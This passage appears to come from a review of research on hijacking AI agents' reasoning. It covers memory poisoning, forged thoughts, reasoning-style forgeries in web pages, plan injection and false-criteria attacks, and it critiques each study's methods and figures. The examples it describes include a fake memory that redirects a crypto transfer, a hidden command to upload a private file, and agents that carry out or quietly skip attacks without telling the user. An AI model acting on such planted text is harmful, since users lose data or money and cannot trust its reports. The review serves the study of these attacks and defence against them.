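If δ were 0.2 and the two similarities were 0.75 and 0.70, the lookup would retrieve the poison by a margin of only 0.05, and the loss would be 0.15. The loss reaches zero once the margin is 0.2.

The particularity and clustering losses closely resemble two losses in AgentPoison, whose search produces actual tokens for the attacker to place in the request. JailAgent leaves the request unchanged, so the agent's own encoder will give it the same embedding whatever the attacker has optimised. Mao and colleagues don't explain how the adjusted embeddings influence retrieval, or how an attacker would turn them back into text to plant. Removing either loss did reduce retrieval in their tests. With GPT-4o on a set of yes-or-no questions, the retrieval rate fell from 73.8% to 60.3% without the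 margin loss and to 69.4% without the clustering loss.

### The access JailAgent needs

JailAgent's attacker needs write access to the memory store, which might also allow plan injection, the rewriting of a saved plan. The method also seems to need the user's request before the agent answers it, because JailAgent extracts its triggers from that request and builds the ranker's training data around it. An attacker would therefore have to read each request as it arrived and change the memory before the agent searched it. JailAgent took 35 to 63 seconds per successful attack, depending on the agent. An insider or someone who had compromised the server might manage this, but someone who could only email the victim could not.

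Mao and colleagues also don't make clear where the ranker runs. They write that the top-scoring candidate becomes "the final output". If they mean the agent's reply, the attacker controls the step that chooses what the agent says and hardly needs a poisoned memory. If they mean the text to plant, the ranker is a tool on the attacker's own machine.

The ranker probably runs on the attacker's side, because the threat model denies the attacker access to the agent's core model, and the planted memory in the published example is a long passage that looks like a language model wrote it. Removing 80% of the candidates lowered human-judged success with GPT-4o on the yes-or-no questions from 62.9% to 56.3%, but retrieval only from 73.8% to 70.7%. Having fewer candidate texts to plant or fewer candidate replies could produce that pattern, so the ablations don't show where the ranker runs.

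### The reported results

Mao and colleagues tested three agents on eight datasets. VideoAgent answered questions about videos from EgoSchema and NExT-QA. ReAct-UALA, an agent in the ReAct format, answered questions from StrategyQA, MMLU and HotpotQA. EHRAgent wrote code to query health records in MIMIC-III, eICU and TREQS.

The seven models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Llama-3.1-70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 3 Pro and ERNIE-3.5, although the published tables include ERNIE only on ReAct-UALA. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the most recent of the seven.

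The study reports three success rates. Retrieval success means the lookup returned poisoned data. LLM-judged success means a language model concluded from the agent's log that the agent had performed the intended "perturbed actions". For human-judged success, at least five experts reviewed each log. The table gives JailAgent's results in percent, with the agent's task accuracy in the last two columns.

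| Dataset | Model | Retrieval | LLM-judged | Human-judged | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, JailAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | GPT-5 | 53.40 | 47.80 | 46.40 | 56.20 | 54.20 |
| EgoSchema | Gemini 3 Pro | 57.40 | 53.40 | 49.60 | 51.20 | 50.20 |
| NExT-QA | GPT-5 | 62.28 | 58.42 | 55.79 | 69.47 | 69.47 |
| NExT-QA | Gemini 3 Pro | 64.21 | 61.23 | 59.82 | 72.63 | 71.93 |
| StrategyQA | GPT-5 | 72.05 | 67.25 | 65.94 | 80.79 | 79.91 |
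| StrategyQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 74.67 | 72.05 | 72.49 | 85.59 | 82.97 |
| MMLU | GPT-5 | 70.18 | 66.84 | 65.79 | 72.28 | 71.93 |
| MMLU | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.81 | 59.65 | 57.72 | 62.28 | 62.98 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-5 | 36.40 | 35.40 | 33.20 | 41.40 | 41.80 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 43.80 | 40.80 | 39.20 | 44.40 | 44.40 |
| MIMIC-III | GPT-5 | 66.38 | 60.17 | 56.72 | 56.55 | 55.52 |
| MIMIC-III | Gemini 3 Pro | 48.97 | 44.83 | 45.34 | 46.72 | 47.41 |
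| eICU | GPT-5 | 91.21 | 89.31 | 89.48 | 46.38 | 45.34 |
| eICU | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.72 | 86.55 | 85.86 | 50.86 | 50.52 |
| TREQS | GPT-5 | 68.10 | 63.70 | 61.55 | 50.00 | 47.34 |
| TREQS | Gemini 3 Pro | 63.91 | 62.47 | 61.25 | 71.78 | 70.86 |

Mao and colleagues report that JailAgent beat AgentPoison by 21.97% in retrieval with GPT-5 on MMLU. That gain is relative, and the rates of 70.18% and 57.54% differ by 12.6 percentage points. In human-judged success with GPT-5, JailAgent's lead over AgentPoison ranges from 2.6 points on MIMIC-III to 12.2 points on StrategyQA. BadChain did slightly better than JailAgent on MIMIC-III, at 57.59% against 56.72%. Mao and colleagues rank the methods by an overall score that averages the three attack rates with accuracy and task completion, so a method can score higher just by interfering less with the task.

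Some entries in the tables are hard to interpret. PAIR is given retrieval rates even though it rewrites the user's prompt and, as Mao and colleagues describe it, plants nothing in memory. With GPT-3.5 on HotpotQA, JailAgent's LLM-judged success was 35.6% and its retrieval success was 34.8%, so the judge must have counted some attacks that retrieved no poison as successful.

JailAgent also got past two defences, a filter for unnatural text and a test that deletes random words from the prompt. Both examine the user's request, which JailAgent doesn't change, so these results don't show how it would perform against a defence that checks memory.

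### A hijack that leaves the answer alone

Accuracy fell by at most 2.7 points in any row of the table, which Mao and colleagues present as evidence of stealth. The meaning of this drop depends on which runs they measured. They define accuracy as performance "under normal, non-attacked conditions", but report a different accuracy for each attack and treat the differences as damage from the attack.

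If the accuracy figures come from clean runs, they don't measure how the agent answered when the attack succeeded. If they come from attacked runs, many successful attacks left the answer correct. With GPT-5 on StrategyQA, 65.94% of runs counted as hijacked and 79.91% ended in the right answer, so at least 45.85% would have been hijacked and still correct.

The comparison with AgentPoison has the same problem. In the re-run by Mao and colleagues, AgentPoison reduced GPT-5's accuracy on MMLU from 72.3% to 61.6%. Chen and colleagues had reported an average loss of less than one point, but on requests without the trigger. If Mao and colleagues left the trigger in, the two studies measured different things.

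Mao and colleagues describe one case in detail, which all three measures counted as a successful attack. VideoAgent has to choose the main tool a person uses in a video. The descriptions of the frames mention a rake twice and a stapler once. JailAgent plants a memory that the person is really using a mysterious tool not shown in any frame. The agent writes several sentences about the unseen tool's influence but still chooses the rake, which is correct.

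AgentPoison's success on the same question is even less convincing. Its planted memory exaggerates the stapler's importance, but the agent dismisses the stapler because it appears only once, and also chooses the rake.

In JailAgent's case, the planted text changed what the agent wrote but not what it chose. This only partly matches the stated aim of causing unintended actions while keeping the final result correct, because the published trace contains no unintended action and is only longer and more confused. If the agent had made extra tool calls to look for the mysterious tool, the attack would have done real harm. Liu and colleagues would count the case as a failure, and it would also fail a test like UDora's that requires the agent to call a chosen tool.

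The human reviews don't settle the matter, because reviewers can only apply the definition of success they are given. The number of reviews is also surprising. The percentages are consistent with counts over whole datasets (65.94% on StrategyQA is 151 of 229 questions), and the tables cover four attacks on every model tested. That comes to about 113,000 logs and, with five reviewers per log, more than 560,000 individual reviews, not counting ablations. Mao and colleagues don't say how many experts took part.

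### Getting a false memory in, and getting the agent to act on it

Two studies from 2025 assume that the attacker can't edit the memory store directly. In one of them, *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025), the attacker supplies a document that looks like ordinary project notes but contains code. The target is a data-analysis agent that runs on GPT-4o and is part of MetaGPT, a framework for software-writing agents. The agent runs the code while reading the notes, and the code builds a memory store of supposedly successful past tasks. Of its 110 records, 100 describe sound practice and ten recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. The attack needs no trigger because the unsafe records resemble requests that users commonly make.

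Srivastava and He then ran 12 ordinary queries. The lookup returned 48 records in total, and 23 of them (47.9%) were poisoned. Random selection would have returned four or five poisoned records. The share was high partly because the agent combines results from a word-matching search and an embedding search, so a poisoned record only has to rank high in one of them.

They conclude that the poisoned records led the agent to adopt unsafe shortcuts, but they report no rate for this; the 47.9% covers only retrieval. They wrote the 12 queries and all 110 records themselves, so the retrieval rate might be much lower in a memory store built from a real user's work. An attacker who can get an agent to run code from a document may also have easier ways to cause harm than planting bad advice in its memory.

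Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, attacked ElizaOS, a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. ElizaOS kept one history for all its users and platforms. The researchers sent an agent a message on Discord that contained invented conversation history followed by a harmless question. The agent answered the question and stored the whole message. Later, when a user on X asked the agent to transfer funds, it sent them to the attacker's address. The transfer took place on a test network with no real money. Marking outside text as untrusted data had stopped a simpler injection, but it didn't stop this attack.

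Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of 166 blockchain tasks with 685 attack cases, to measure the effect. They compared false memories with injections in tool results on four models, using the same core text for both. The strongest model resisted almost all the injections in tool results, but false memories succeeded against it in 55.1% of cases.

CrAIBench puts the false memories in the prompt, so it tests whether the agent acts on them but not whether it retrieves them. The memories also appear next to the user's request, where a model may give text more weight than it gives a tool result. Some of the difference may therefore come from the text's position, whether or not the model treats it as memory. Fine-tuning a small open model on similar attacks cut the attacks' success rate from 85.1% to 1.7%, but the test covered only 31 single-step tasks and did not include an attacker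 who adapted to the change.

### Retrieval success and behavioural success

AgentPoison measured both retrieval and behaviour, while MemoryGraft measures only retrieval and CrAIBench only behaviour. On average over AgentPoison's three agents, 81.2% of lookups returned only poisoned examples, and in those cases the agent chose the attacker's action 59.4% of the time. The "> 80%" attack success rate in the abstract of *AgentPoison* matches the retrieval figure.

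Chen and colleagues also report how often the attack had its intended effect on the environment, such as a collision for a driving agent. The average was 62.6%, but some of the underlying results are puzzling. In one set-up with Llama 3 on the health-records agent, the retrieval rate was 96.7%. The agent then chose the attacker's action only 7.7% of the time, yet the final effect appeared in 68.9% of cases. Ordinary mistakes may account for much of that figure, since this agent completed only 32.8% of its tasks correctly without an attack, but the paper doesn't report how often the same effect occurred without one.

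*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete measurements. The attacker acts only once, adding text to one tool result, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks in new sessions. The paper tests five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model from 2026. The "stored" column gives the share of runs in which some version of the planted text reached memory. The other columns give percentages of later tasks. "Optimised" means that a language model rewrote the planted text using feedback from trial runs.

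| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved | Acted on, all later tasks | Acted on, when retrieved | Acted on, when retrieved (optimised) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 21.02 | 23.39 | 47.13 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 7.76 | 23.21 | 30.41 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 15.30 | 23.59 | 64.06 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 7.90 | 13.93 | 29.33 |
| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 20.38 | 23.65 | 32.07 |

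With unoptimised text, only about a quarter of retrievals led the agent to pursue the attacker's objective on four of the systems, and fewer did on Mem0. On A-MEM, the retrieval rate was 90%, but the agent acted on the poison in only 21% of later tasks, so reporting retrieval alone would overstate the attack's success. Graphiti stored the text almost every time but often failed to return it. In one case that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but its search returned only short facts about relationships, which omitted the instruction.

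Optimisation can greatly increase the effect without making retrieval much more common. On Letta, it raised the retrieval rate from 65% to 72% and the share of retrievals the agent acted on from 24% to 64%.

Existing memories made the attack harder. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation and mixed tasks from different domains, Letta never acted on the poison in later tasks. The agent using Memora acted on it in 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45.2% of runs. The per-run figure may matter more for a payment agent, since a single diverted transfer can lose money.

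JailAgent's rates look unusual beside these results. In every row of its table, human-judged success is between 85% and 98% of retrieval success, so nearly every retrieval seems to have counted as a hijack. JailAgent's looser definition of success probably explains much of the difference. *MemoryDojo* requires the agent to carry out a stated objective, while JailAgent's judges accepted a trace in which the agent mentioned a mysterious tool and then gave the right answer. The two studies also use different models, agents and planted texts, any of which could contribute.

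## Forged thoughts and forged plans in the agent's context

A poisoned memory works only if the agent retrieves it and then reasons its way to the attacker's action. Some researchers instead forge the reasoning itself, either by writing the agent's next thought or by planting imitation reasoning in a document the agent will read. A forged thought supplies the agent's conclusion, whereas a fabricated tool record gives it a false fact to reason from.

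### Writing the agent's next thought

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking ReAct Agents*, called the technique thought injection. They used InjecAgent, one of the benchmarks in the UDora experiments, and focused on its 510 cases of direct harm. Instead of running real tools, they had GPT-4o-mini generate a plausible result for each call.

After the agent read the attacker's request, the researchers wrote its next thought for it, a decision to carry out the request, and let the agent continue. For the mailbox assistant, this would mean letting it read the attacker's email and then inserting the thought that it will forward the invoice. Someone who can only send email can't insert that thought. The experiment tests how much the agent's action depends on the thought.

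The table gives success rates in percent. In the last three rows, a harmless request for a calculation accompanied the malicious one.

| Condition | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3-70B | GPT-4o-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious request only | 30.3 | 70.5 | 57.5 | 9.3 | 41.9 |
| Malicious request, forged thought accepts it | 98.3 | 77.6 | 79.7 | 95.4 | 87.8 |
| Both requests, no forged thought | 71.8 | 96.0 | 93.9 | 65.5 | 81.8 |
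| Both requests, forged thought accepts only the harmless one | 96.4 | 96.5 | 95.9 | 83.3 | 93.0 |
| Both requests, forged thought accepts both | 99.2 | 97.0 | 96.7 | 95.4 | 97.1 |

GPT-4o-mini went from 9.3% to 95.4% when only the thought changed, which is direct evidence that the reasoning trace can determine the action. The effect on Llama-3.1 was only seven percentage points. The paper's text says that thought injection without the harmless request scored "above 83%" for all models, but its table lists both Llama models below 80%.

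Nakash and colleagues conclude that a ReAct agent does most of its safety checking while it writes a thought and seldom reconsiders afterwards. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the agent complies because the forged thought replaced one in which it might have objected, whether or not it trusts what the forged thought says.

In the harmless-thought control, a forged thought that mentioned only the calculation still raised the mean from 81.8% to 93.0%. A thought that also accepted the malicious request added only four more points, so most of the gain didn't depend on endorsing the attack. In the benchmark's data-theft cases, the harmless thought instead lowered the mean from 80.2% to 76.2%, while the thought accepting both requests raised it to 95.4%. A forged thought about the user's own task, mentioning neither request, would have been a useful further control.

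### A small request first

The harmless request is itself an attack, and an outsider can carry it out. The attacker puts a trivial task, such as a sum, in the same email or web page as the malicious request. Nakash and colleagues named the attack after the foot-in-the-door effect in social psychology, where people who agree to a small favour become more likely to agree to a large one.

Across eight kinds of harmless task, the average success rate rose from 41.9% to 76.4%. GPT-4o-mini showed the largest increase, from 9.3% to 54.1%. Placing the harmless request before the malicious one in the text, instead of after it, added 13.1 points, while asking the agent to do it first added only 4.6.

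The effect mostly disappeared when the harmless task needed a tool the agent didn't have. The average over eight such tools was 47.0%, and both Llama models resisted this version slightly better than the plain attack. The paper's headline gain of 15 points for unfamiliar tools comes from the calculator, the most effective of the eight.

These rates leave out invalid outputs, such as calls to tools that don't exist. Nakash and colleagues say that the share of valid outputs stayed stable, but for Llama-3.1 it rose from 51.2% under the plain attack to 88.8% when the attack included a harmless request the agent could carry out. If invalid outputs count as failures, the success rate on Llama-3.1 rises from about 36% to 81%, a gain of 45 points, compared with 21 in the published averages. Leaving out invalid outputs therefore hides part of the effect. The rise in valid outputs also suggests that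 the harmless request helped this model produce usable tool calls.

### Checking the thought before the action

Nakash and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes wrote that a request looked odd and then carried it out anyway. The researchers tried three defences that add a check between an agent's thought and its action.

The lightest defence was an extra instruction telling the agent to reflect on the safety of each thought. Against the foot-in-the-door attack, it changed the attack's success rate by less than five percentage points on every model, and on Mixtral the rate went up. The second defence used a separate model to check each thought only for signs of hesitation. It raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless thoughts but let through between 62% and 86% of attacks. The third used the separate model to judge whether it was safe and appropriate to proceed. It reduced the attack success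 rate to between 2.0% and 12.7% but flagged 16% of the harmless thoughts.

At a false-alarm rate of 16% per thought, an agent with five checked thoughts would trigger at least one false alarm in 58% of harmless tasks (1 − 0.84⁵) if the alarms were independent. The true figure could be higher or lower, because GPT-4o generated the harmless thoughts and a working agent's thoughts might differ.

The results probably overstate how well the third defence works. Its instructions included worked examples that closely resemble the benchmark's cases, and the attacker didn't adapt to it. Nakash and colleagues also left thought injection out of the defence tests, arguing that a harmful thought would trigger the check anyway. A forged thought that mentions only a sum might well pass, although the check could still catch the attack at the agent's next thought.

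### Telling reasoning by its style

Nakash and colleagues put their forged thought where the agent's own would go. An outsider has to put a forged thought in an email or web page, which the agent's software then labels as tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigates whether this label protects the agent.

Chat systems use reserved markers to assign each stretch of text a role: system, user, reasoning, assistant or tool. Developers intend agents to treat tool output as information, never as commands. Ye and colleagues propose that models identify a text's role mainly by how it sounds. Under this hypothesis, which they call role confusion, a model trusts a web page passage that sounds like its own reasoning as it normally trusts that reasoning.

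Such a passage could work in at least two other ways. The model might identify the source correctly but either find the argument convincing or ignore the ranking of roles. To separate these explanations, Ye and colleagues first tested six OpenAI models as chatbots on 313 harmful requests. For each request, a second language model wrote a passage that imitated the target's reasoning style and concluded that the request was allowed. Adding the forged passage raised compliance from at most 4% of requests to more than 80% for three models, and to between 17% and 52% for the three GPT-5 models.

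The researchers then gave the forgeries absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt. These succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. When the second model rewrote the same arguments in ordinary prose, success fell from 61% to 10%. These results are good evidence that success depends mostly on the style of the forgery rather than the persuasiveness of its argument. The evidence is imperfect because a language model did the rewriting and was also told to remove repetition, which could weaken a passage for other reasons.

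Ye and colleagues also changed one feature at a time. Success fell from 61% to 26% when they altered sentence structure, and to 42% when they replaced a single characteristic phrase. They attribute these results to one model, gpt-oss-20b, but the 61% starting rate matches the average over all six models, and elsewhere they report over 80% for gpt-oss-20b, so the ordering of the features is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

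### Measuring roles inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from these states. Ye and colleagues built one to read roles. For a hidden state h, it gives each role r the probability

P(r | h) = exp(wᵣ · h + bᵣ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ · h + bₖ)

where the weights w and b come from training and the sum runs over all the roles. They call the probability of the reasoning role "CoTness", after chain of thought, and the probability of the user role "Userness".

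In conversations, reasoning markers always surround text that sounds like reasoning, so a probe trained on them couldn't separate the effect of the markers from the effect of the style. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one separately in the markers for each of the five roles. Only the markers differed between versions of a passage, so the probe could learn only their effect.

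They then applied the probe to a conversation about growing tomatoes. The model's reasoning scored 85% for CoTness with the correct markers and 83% with every marker removed. When the researchers marked the whole conversation as user text, the reasoning still scored 85% for CoTness and 2% for Userness. In a larger test on 200 conversations and four open models, they marked users' messages as tool output, but the messages still scored between 76% and 88% for Userness and never above 20% for the tool role.

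For the system role in gpt-oss-20b, the most important cue was how early the text appeared, rather than its style. Unmarked text at the very start scored close to 100%, while a correctly marked system prompt that began at token 100 scored about 5%. The general claim is therefore that cues an attacker can copy outweigh the markers, and that style is the most important of these cues for reasoning.

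The probe learned only from markers but also responds to style, so the two must affect overlapping features of the hidden state. This is well established for the four models, which have between 20 and 120 billion parameters. The hidden state could still record the text's correct source in directions the probe doesn't measure, since the probe measures only a few and the hidden state has thousands of dimensions.

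### The test on 100 web pages

For the agent test, Ye and colleagues gave a ReAct agent a command-line tool and asked it to summarise a Wikipedia page. Each of the 100 pages came in two versions. Both contained a hidden command, written as if by the user, to send a private file to an outside server, and one also had a paragraph of forged reasoning after the command that justified it. In the published transcript, the user's request also warned the agent about malicious commands in the page.

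The plain command succeeded in 0–2% of cases on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. Adding the forged reasoning raised success to between 56% and 70% on every model. In the main text, success means that the agent uploaded the file, but according to the appendix, a language model judged whether the agent had tried to upload it, even if the upload failed. The success rates therefore measure the agent's decision, which is the right thing to measure for this hypothesis, but they may overstate how much data would have got out.

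Besides differing in style, the second version of each page is longer, repeats the request and gives a reason for obeying it. Ye and colleagues ran the rewritten-prose control only on chatbots, so we can't tell from the agent test alone how much of the increase came from imitating the model's reasoning. Judging by the chatbot results, much of it probably did. Testing a third version of each page, with the same justification in ordinary prose, would have answered the question for agents.

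The probe's readings fit the hypothesis. Averaged over the 100 attacks, the forged reasoning scored 84% for CoTness and 11% for the tool role, although it arrived as tool output. The hidden command scored 51% for Userness.

The tested models date from 2025. Ye and colleagues expected safety training to counter this particular attack without fixing the underlying confusion.

### Does the internal score explain the behaviour?

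Ye and colleagues also claim that role confusion causes the attacks to succeed. They grouped 626 chatbot attacks by CoTness, and the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest group to 90% in the highest. But half of these attacks were the original forgeries and half the rewritten ones. The originals had both higher CoTness and a higher success rate, so pooling the two sets would produce a rising curve even if CoTness didn't predict success within either set.

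Their second analysis is better protected against this problem. They placed one fixed command inside 212 different wrappers, some of which declared that the text came from the user, and ran 1,000 attacks on an agent using gpt-oss-20b. Success rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the highest. They also fitted a regression that allows for the role each wrapper declared. With u for Userness and p for the probability of success, it is

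log(p / (1 − p)) = −2.16 + 6.01u + 0.84 (if declared user) − 0.64 (if declared tool)

When a wrapper presents the command as the assistant's text, the predicted success rate rises from 17% at a Userness (u) of 0.1 to 70% at 0.5. Userness therefore helps predict success even when the declared role is the same. This correlation may not be causal, because a feature of the wrapper, such as its formatting, could raise both Userness and compliance.

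To show causation, researchers have to change the hidden state itself. *CounterSteer* (2026) pushed the model's hidden states along the direction associated with the user role. On gpt-oss-20b, this changed how often attacks succeeded. On Qwen3-30B, a push of comparable strength did not change the success rate, but pushing along a different direction, associated with following injected commands, did. The paper calls the role reading a "model-specific correlate". Ye and colleagues ran both of their prediction analyses on gpt-oss-20b, so their causal account is best supported for that model and may not extend to others.

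*CounterSteer* also found an internal direction that cleanly separated attacks from harmless text, but pushing along it had almost no effect, with success rates of 29.9% and 30.3%. Evidently, a signal can predict an attack's outcome very well without helping to cause it.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) reports a result more favourable to the hypothesis. In Qwen models, copying the role component of the hidden state from one run into another caused large changes in which tool the model chose. But the two runs required different tools, so the copied component may have carried information about the tool as well as the role, and the disagreement over Qwen remains open.

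Role probes have had moderate success as detectors. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) adapted them to two newer models and measured how often an attack scored higher than a harmless text. The results ranged from 63% to 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper labels the test exploratory.

### One model's voice or another's

If a forgery's authority comes from its style, it should work better in the target model's own style than in another model's. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston et al., 2026) tested this on two large open models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2.

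The experiments used an isolated network of three machines in software containers, with fresh containers for every run. The agent's job was to summarise a business document that contained the planted text. One malicious task, which takes one critical step, was to open a connection through which an outsider could read secrets on the agent's machine. The other takes several critical steps and was to insert a hidden weakness into a software project and publish the change. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the whole malicious task, and a person reviewed every transcript.

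The planted text came in three forms. One was a plain request, presented as a security exercise. The other two were copies of the reasoning that MiniMax and GLM wrote while working on that request, which the researchers had given them openly. The researchers tested each form with and without the markers that normally surround reasoning, with 50 runs per combination and 1,200 in all. "Silent" in the table means the agent's final answer didn't mention the planted text, whether or not the attack succeeded. All figures are percentages, with marked text first and unmarked text second.

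| Target and task | Planted text | Success | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, outside access | MiniMax's reasoning | 42 / 8 | 71 / 65 |
| | GLM's reasoning | 20 / 6 | 80 / 91 |
| | Plain request | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| MiniMax, code tampering | MiniMax's reasoning | 50 / 10 | 68 / 40 |
| | GLM's reasoning | 14 / 2 | 77 / 84 |
| | Plain request | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| GLM, outside access | GLM's reasoning | 16 / 2 | 100 / 98 |
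| | MiniMax's reasoning | 0 / 0 | 92 / 22 |
| | Plain request | 0 / 0 | 18 / 0 |
| GLM, code tampering | GLM's reasoning | 0 / 0 | 90 / 90 |
| | MiniMax's reasoning | 2 / 0 | 86 / 42 |
| | Plain request | 0 / 0 | 4 / 6 |

The plain request failed in all 400 of its runs, and the agents nearly always reported it. MiniMax complied most often when given its own reasoning, as hypothesized. GLM did the same on the first task, but on the second it never complied with its own reasoning and complied once with MiniMax's.

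Illendula and colleagues don't count refusals separately, so a failed run could mean that the agent declined, ignored the text, or tried and got stuck. With GLM's own reasoning in markers on the first task, 16% of runs succeeded and no final answer mentioned the text, so in most runs the agent neither completed the attack nor told the user about it. A user reading only the summary couldn't have told these runs from the successful ones. Several "silent" percentages are odd numbers, which 50 runs can't produce, so the reviewers must have left a few runs out of that count.

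The paper attributes the difference between the forms to voice and "not instruction". That goes too far, because the copied reasoning also contains the model's own plan for carrying out the task, which the plain request lacks. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this in their limitations. Rewriting each model's plan in the other's style would separate the effect of voice from the effect of the plan.

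The effect of the markers also complicates the claim by Ye and colleagues that style overrides markers. On MiniMax, adding markers to text in the model's own style multiplied the success rate by about five. Both findings can hold if a marker inside a document acts as one more copied cue, but then markers matter much more on some models than the probe readings suggest. In a separate chatbot test with short, generic forgeries, Illendula and colleagues found that markers raised success from 3.8% to 13.4% on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

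Models are poor at detecting tampered reasoning when asked about it directly. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the reasoning traces of four open models on exam-style questions and asked the models which ones had changed. Accuracy was no better than chance (50%) without a warning that edits were possible, and usually only slightly better with one. The models were no better at detecting edits to their own traces than to another model's.

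*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) cautions that models tend to say "yes" when asked whether they have detected something. In Napa and colleagues' design, always answering "yes" would score 50%, so this bias can't inflate the accuracy, though it could hide some ability. MiniMax's greater susceptibility to its own style doesn't contradict these results, because text can affect what a model does even if the model can't report where the text came from. Napa and colleagues couldn't test the leading commercial models, because outsiders can't fill in those models' reasoning.

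### Rewriting the plan

Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues (2025), in *Context manipulation attacks*, a team that overlaps with the one behind the ElizaOS attack, tested what happens when an attacker alters a web agent's stored plan. Their main target, Agent-E, has one model that plans and another that operates the browser. If the planner's context is

c = (p, d, k, h, P)

where p is the user's request, d the data from web pages, k fixed knowledge such as the system prompt, h the history and P the plan, then plan injection changes P and leaves the rest alone.

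The researchers inserted steps once, into the agent's first plan. In the crudest version, the added steps were unrelated to the user's task. A second version made them relevant to the task, and a third linked the user's goal to the attacker's through a chain of plausible intermediate steps.

Success depended heavily on the task. Relevant steps got Agent-E to express a chosen opinion in 94.7% of runs, but to give a chosen false answer to a factual question in only 18.7%. When the goal was to send the user's private details to an outside site, unrelated steps never worked, relevant steps worked in 35.6% of runs, and chained steps worked in 53.3%. This suggests that the planner checks its plan against the user's request, but that the check fails when the added steps look like a reasonable extension.

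Patlan and colleagues compared plan injection with ordinary injection on 45 web tasks, again targeting private details. Without defences, both attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. They then added two defences by marking web content as data and putting safety rules in the system prompt. On Agent-E, ordinary injection succeeded far less often, but chained plan injection still worked in 46% of cases. On Browser-use, a simpler agent with no separate planner, the equivalent attack on stored memory worked in 63% of cases.

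According to the abstract, plan injection was up to three times as successful as comparable prompt-based attacks. The introduction instead gives the threefold figure as the advantage of chained steps over unrelated ones. The comparison with prompt-based attacks also favours plan injection by design, because marking web content as data can't protect a plan that the attacker edits directly. Still, the experiment shows that an agent with good protection against hostile web pages may have none for its own notes.

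How much this matters depends on who can edit those notes. Patlan and colleagues call their attacker restricted because it can't change the user's request, the web pages or the system prompt, but it still needs write access to the stored context. They argue that such access is realistic because agents often keep their context on the user's device or with an outside cloud service, where weak storage or a malicious browser extension could expose it. They also cite a DeepSeek database containing chat histories and access keys that was left open to the public in 2025.

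These routes are more plausible for long-lived memory than for Agent-E's plan, which exists for only one session. An attacker would have to change the plan after the planner wrote it and before the agent finished. Someone who controls a browser extension may also be able to take the user's details without involving the agent.

An attacker without such access would have to get the agent itself to write the false step. *AgentLAB* (2026) shows that agents can save text planted in emails, code and shop pages as if it were the user's preferences. But Patlan and colleagues didn't test whether text on a web page could end up in Agent-E's plan the same way.

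## False criteria and false facts that leave the task unchanged

An attacker who can't edit an agent's plan can still mislead the agent about whatever it is judging. When the mailbox assistant decides whether a message is spam, it relies on a rule for what counts as spam and on facts about the message. If either is false, the assistant can do what the user asked and still decide wrongly.

Liu and colleagues' Criteria Attack targets the rule the agent applies. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the agent false facts by disguising their own text as information from its tools.

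### Turning a rule of thumb into a strict rule

Liu and colleagues presented Criteria Attack at the same July 2026 conference as JailAgent. They built it to fit their narrow definition of reasoning hijacking, so the attacker adds text to a message but never directly orders the model to give a certain label or do a different task.

First, a language model on the attacker's side reads labelled examples and lists reasons for each label. Software groups similar reasons by their embeddings and keeps one from each group. This leaves a short list of rules of thumb, such as that spam tends to open with an impersonal greeting. The attacker's model then checks the target message against the rules for its correct label and keeps those the message fails. If C is the list of rules, and g(x, c) is 1 when message x meets rule c and 0 when it doesn't, the useful rules are

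M(x) = {c ∈ C : g(x, c) = 0}

This set is rarely empty, because the rules only describe tendencies. If each of ten rules fitted 80% of spam, the average spam message would fail two of them.

Suppose a shop sends an unwanted advert for garden furniture that greets the user by name. The attacker adds a passage in which they claim that only messages with impersonal greetings count as spam, and conclude that this one can't be spam because it uses the user's name. Impersonal greetings are common in spam, but a message can be spam without one.

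This attacker needs much less access than UDora's or JailAgent's. The sender of a message already has its text, and the method uses neither the victim model's weights nor its replies. It does use labelled examples, but these can be artificial. When Liu and colleagues had a model write 1,000 emails and derived the rules from them, the attack succeeded on real emails 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% when the rules came from real emails.

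### Why the justification matters

The experiments covered spam in the Enron email collection, toxic comments from Wikipedia and negative film reviews from IMDb. Five open models from 2025, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, each served as both attacker and victim. Success rates count only the items that the victim had labelled correctly before the attack.

The table shows how often different versions of the added text changed the label, in percent. Qwen3-30B was the attacker throughout.

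| Added text | Qwen3-4B: toxic / reviews / spam | Gemma-3-27B: toxic / reviews / spam |
|---|---|---|
| Two failed rules, with justification | 89.9 / 78.2 / 92.7 | 93.7 / 93.9 / 96.1 |
| One failed rule, with justification | 86.6 / 91.4 / 90.3 | 91.9 / 93.2 / 96.1 |
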